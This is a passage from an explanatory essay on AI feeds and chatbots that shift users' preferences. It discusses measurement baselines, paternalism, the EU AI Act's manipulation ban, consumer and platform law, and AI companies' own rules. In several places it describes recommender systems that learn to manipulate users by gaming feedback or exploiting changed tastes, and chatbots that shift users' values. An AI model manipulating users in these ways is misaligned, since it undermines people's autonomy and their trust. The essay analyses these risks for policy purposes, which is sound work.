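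Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention several possible baselines for judging a feed's influence, including random posts, posts in time order, a competitor's feed and no platform. These could lead people in different directions. People can become more polarised even without a feed, and if the baseline assumes that they do, a feed that made them less polarised would count as a large influence. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the baseline because a site that ranked posts by votes would probably show it, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

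A company would also have an interest in choosing a lenient baseline. If it compared each new version of its feed with the previous one, every update could stay within the limit while users' preferences moved further from where they started. A fixed baseline would prevent this but would become less realistic each year, as people changed for other reasons.

### Is it paternalistic to protect existing preferences?

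Protecting people's preferences can look paternalistic. If Alice's assistant held her to her first request and refused to order fast food, it would override what she, an adult, now says she wants. Carroll and colleagues raise the same worry about urging Diana to exercise, since she may be right that she wants to be left alone.

A limit on AI influence can also look conservative, because it would protect preferences that older and less visible influences have produced. Kanwal and Tran cite research on how gender and racial inequalities shape what people want from work and how willing they are to stand up for themselves. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence.

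One reply is that these limits apply to the system, not the person. The jogger can still join a running club, read about marathons or lose interest in them. People can also ask to be influenced. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. Kanwal and Tran's budget has no exception for such requests, but developers could add one. Alice's case is harder because she made two conflicting requests. An assistant could ask her in advance how she wants it to handle a change of mind.

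A feed has to show people something, so it will influence them whatever its designers do, but that doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but Jones still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. This example fits deliberate steering well. If a feed learned to steer people by itself, its designers are more like a passenger whose large rucksack keeps knocking people over. They may not have meant to cause the problem, but they should fix it once they know about it.

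Defenders of "libertarian paternalism", the idea that institutions may guide people's choices without restricting them, want to help people achieve their own goals without changing those goals. Franklin and colleagues doubt that helping people achieve their goals can be so easily separated from changing them, because what people do affects what they want. An app that gets someone to walk more for their health may leave them caring about their step count for its own sake.

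Existing preferences that harm people are the hardest case for anyone who wants to limit AI influence. A feed could secretly hide betting videos from people who seem addicted to gambling, which might well help them. That would still be manipulation by Susser and colleagues' standard, like the secret plan to post articles about calories. The feed could instead show people what it had detected and offer to hide the videos, but some of those who most need help would refuse. Doctors face similar refusals, but they have established ways to assess whether a patient can make the decision, while a feed has only a record of what someone watched.

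## Do laws and company rules cover preference change?

The European Union bans some manipulation by AI systems, but the ban depends on what people do and what harm follows, not on what they come to want. Most other laws and company rules have a similar focus. A feed that slowly changed someone's tastes would probably not break them unless the new tastes led to harm.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

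Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several conditions are met. The techniques must be intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by making them appreciably less able to make an informed decision. This must lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explain each condition, but they don't bind the courts.

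Suppose the jogger whose feed has left them longing to run marathons has now trained every weekend for a year, and is healthy and happy with the change.

The Commission describes subliminal techniques as ones that influence people who are unaware of the influence, how it works or how it affects their decisions, values or opinions. The feed could fit that description, although most of the examples are things like images that flash by too quickly to notice. The feed might also count as purposefully manipulative, even if nobody intended it to be, because the Commission includes systems that learn manipulation from their training data or by gaming human feedback.

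It excludes "merely incidental" manipulation, but only if the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. A regulator might therefore need to know whether the feed had learned to exploit the change in the jogger's tastes, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, or the change was a by-product.

The jogger watches more and trains more, which a regulator could point to as **distorted behaviour**. The Commission requires a substantial effect, but a regulator can act before it happens if it is likely enough. The Commission also says that the timing of the harm doesn't matter, and mentions addiction-like behaviour, so a slow influence can break the law.

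The **impaired decision** condition fits preference change badly. The feed has changed how much the jogger wants to run without making them worse at deciding how to get what they want. They may know all about training and injuries and weigh them carefully before entering a race. A regulator could answer that the Commission's definition of an informed decision includes knowing how the AI system may have affected one's behaviour. But few people know this about any feed, so on this reading most decisions influenced by recommendations would be uninformed.

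The jogger's case almost certainly fails the **significant harm** requirement. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and a year of weekend training is none of these for someone who enjoys it. The Commission also counts cumulative effects and the number of people affected, but if everyone whose tastes changed is healthy and content, there may be no harm to add up.

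The Commission makes the same distinction in its examples. A well-being chatbot that gets people to exercise without rest or water could break the law, because someone might have a heart attack. A music service that detects users' moods and picks songs to match is outside the ban, as long as it avoids playing too many depressing ones. The Commission doesn't discuss whether such a service might change what people like to listen to. It also considers a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking to be outside the ban, since the benefits outweigh the discomfort.

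Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require the system to impair a person's decision, so it is easier to apply when a feed has shaped a child's tastes. The Commission warns that exploiting children could help shape their values and beliefs. But the system must still distort the child's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is likely to. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability here because anyone can experience it, so a companion app that exploited lonely adults would be banned only if it met the conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

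The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after they took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes an amendment, published in July 2026, that added two prohibitions from 2 December. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), these cover sexual imagery made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not manipulation.

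### Should the ban cover preferences?

Matija Franklin and two co-authors argued in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that a law about behaviour could miss some AI systems that distort people's preferences. Such a system might not harmfully change someone's behaviour until much later, and nothing would look wrong in the meantime. They proposed that the Act also ban AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences.

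The objection was to a 2023 draft, but the final Act still refers to behaviour. The Commission's guidelines address part of the objection, because under them a regulator can act before the harm appears. That helps only if someone can foresee the harm when the preferences change. It doesn't help if the only complaint is that a company changed what people want without their agreement.

*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes recognising two further harms: lost time and lost autonomy. The jogger might then have grounds to complain about a year of weekends spent running, even without an injury. But that time was lost only if the jogger had something better to do, and the jogger no longer believes there was anything better. Counting lost autonomy as a harm would avoid that problem, but regulators would need to decide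 which influences reduce autonomy, which philosophers disagree about.

One argument against widening the ban is that the word "distort" implies that people have undistorted preferences to compare with. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* defines a preference as any mental process, conscious or unconscious, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. By that definition, a catchy song changes preferences. A company facing a fine of 7 per cent of its turnover could reasonably object that it had no way to know which changes were illegal. The Commission says regulators should interpret the existing bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

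Proving that a system had changed people's preferences would also be difficult, because a regulator would have to show what people would have wanted without it, and detecting a small shift takes a very large study. Users might not help, since those whose preferences had changed most could be the most satisfied. Regulators could instead rely on evidence that a system was likely to shift preferences, as they already can with changes in behaviour, but researchers have little such evidence.

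A wider ban could also catch ordinary advertising, which often tries to make people want things. According to Recital 29, in the Act's official introduction, the ban is aimed at significant harms to health or finances. The guidelines state that advertising is not manipulative in itself. If changing a preference were enough to break the law, courts would have to distinguish a perfume advertisement from a manipulative feed without considering harm. The maker of a music app that led a child to love the piano might also have to defend it.

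These objections are strong against a general ban on changing preferences but weaker against requiring large companies to look for such changes and report them, because a company can measure a shift without first deciding whether it is wrong.

### What platform and consumer law add

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services, including their recommender systems, pose to society. These risks include harm to public debate and to people's mental well-being. This duty suits slow influences better than the AI Act does, because nobody has to identify a single bad decision. But the Digital Services Act doesn't list changed preferences as a risk, so a platform might never measure them.

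The same Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer a version that isn't based on profiling users. People can then leave a personalised feed, but its influence may continue if they have already followed accounts that the algorithm promoted, as Gauthier and colleagues found users did on X. Platforms must also label advertisements, although labels made no clear difference in the experiment with sponsored books.

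EU consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act because it doesn't require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. A company can break the rules by presenting accurate information misleadingly. The directive was written with purchases in mind, but in November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing it with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal explicitly counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision.

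If an app's feed shaped the jogger's tastes to keep them watching, each extra hour could count as a decision that the law protects, even if the jogger never bought anything. A regulator would still have to show that the app had used an unfair practice that was likely to affect how long people stayed. The jogger's new love of marathons would matter to the case only as a way of keeping them on the app.

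The proposal would also ban any business from using an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the proposal omits a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which the Commission's impact assessment favoured. The proposal would ban personalised advertising only when it targets minors or uses sensitive data, such as health information.

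*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies two recent proposals, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Rules about design could be easier to enforce than rules about preferences, because an inspector can examine a feature without knowing what any user wants. But design rules would not cover a feed that had no addictive features and still changed people's tastes through its selection of content.

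Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports the Commission's estimate that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. That is close to what the article on the OECD website had asked for. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes parts of the proposal but thinks it leaves too much for users to do themselves. This is a particular problem with preference change, because people who don't notice it have no reason to change their settings. The European Parliament and national governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

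### Laws outside the EU

American federal law is broadly similar. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, which mislead consumers, and against unfair ones, which must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The deception rule mainly concerns beliefs and the unfairness rule concerns harm, so neither would easily cover the contented jogger's case.

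A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 restricts AI manipulation of human behaviour, but more narrowly than the EU's ban. It applies only when someone develops or deploys an AI system with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. A feed that learned by itself to manipulate people would not meet that condition. A 2024 New York law on children's feeds instead requires platforms to get parental consent before using a child's data to select what they see. This requirement applies whether or not anyone can prove that the feed changed the child.

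China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", and forbid algorithms that encourage addiction or excessive spending. The rules protect people from some influences, but they also illustrate a danger in letting governments regulate preferences directly, since a government may use that power to promote the preferences it likes.

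### What AI companies' rules cover

Companies can set stricter rules for their own models than the law does. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions. In September 2025, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. A slow change in millions of people's tastes would probably fall below this threshold, which also isn't aimed at changes that happen without misuse.

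In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk in its equivalent framework and left it to other policies, including the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The versions published in 2025 forbid a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or emphasising some viewpoints over others. These rules mostly protect beliefs, and they sit alongside rules about honesty and objectivity. The rule on emphasis also limits how a model directs users' attention, so it could apply to a chatbot that made someone prefer a flat by dwelling on its natural light.

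Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closest to covering preferences and values. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. Those rules are about beliefs and actions, but Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid encouraging people to rely on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection. This resembles Ashton and Franklin's proposal to judge influence by people's meta-preferences and has the same weakness, because months of conversation could change what someone would endorse.

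These documents mainly address what a model tries to do or what someone might use it for. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots had instructions not to advocate any values, yet people's value priorities still shifted temporarily. A model could therefore comply with a rule against manipulation and still change what its users care about. To detect this, the company would have to measure its users' preferences over time, which none of the three documents requires.
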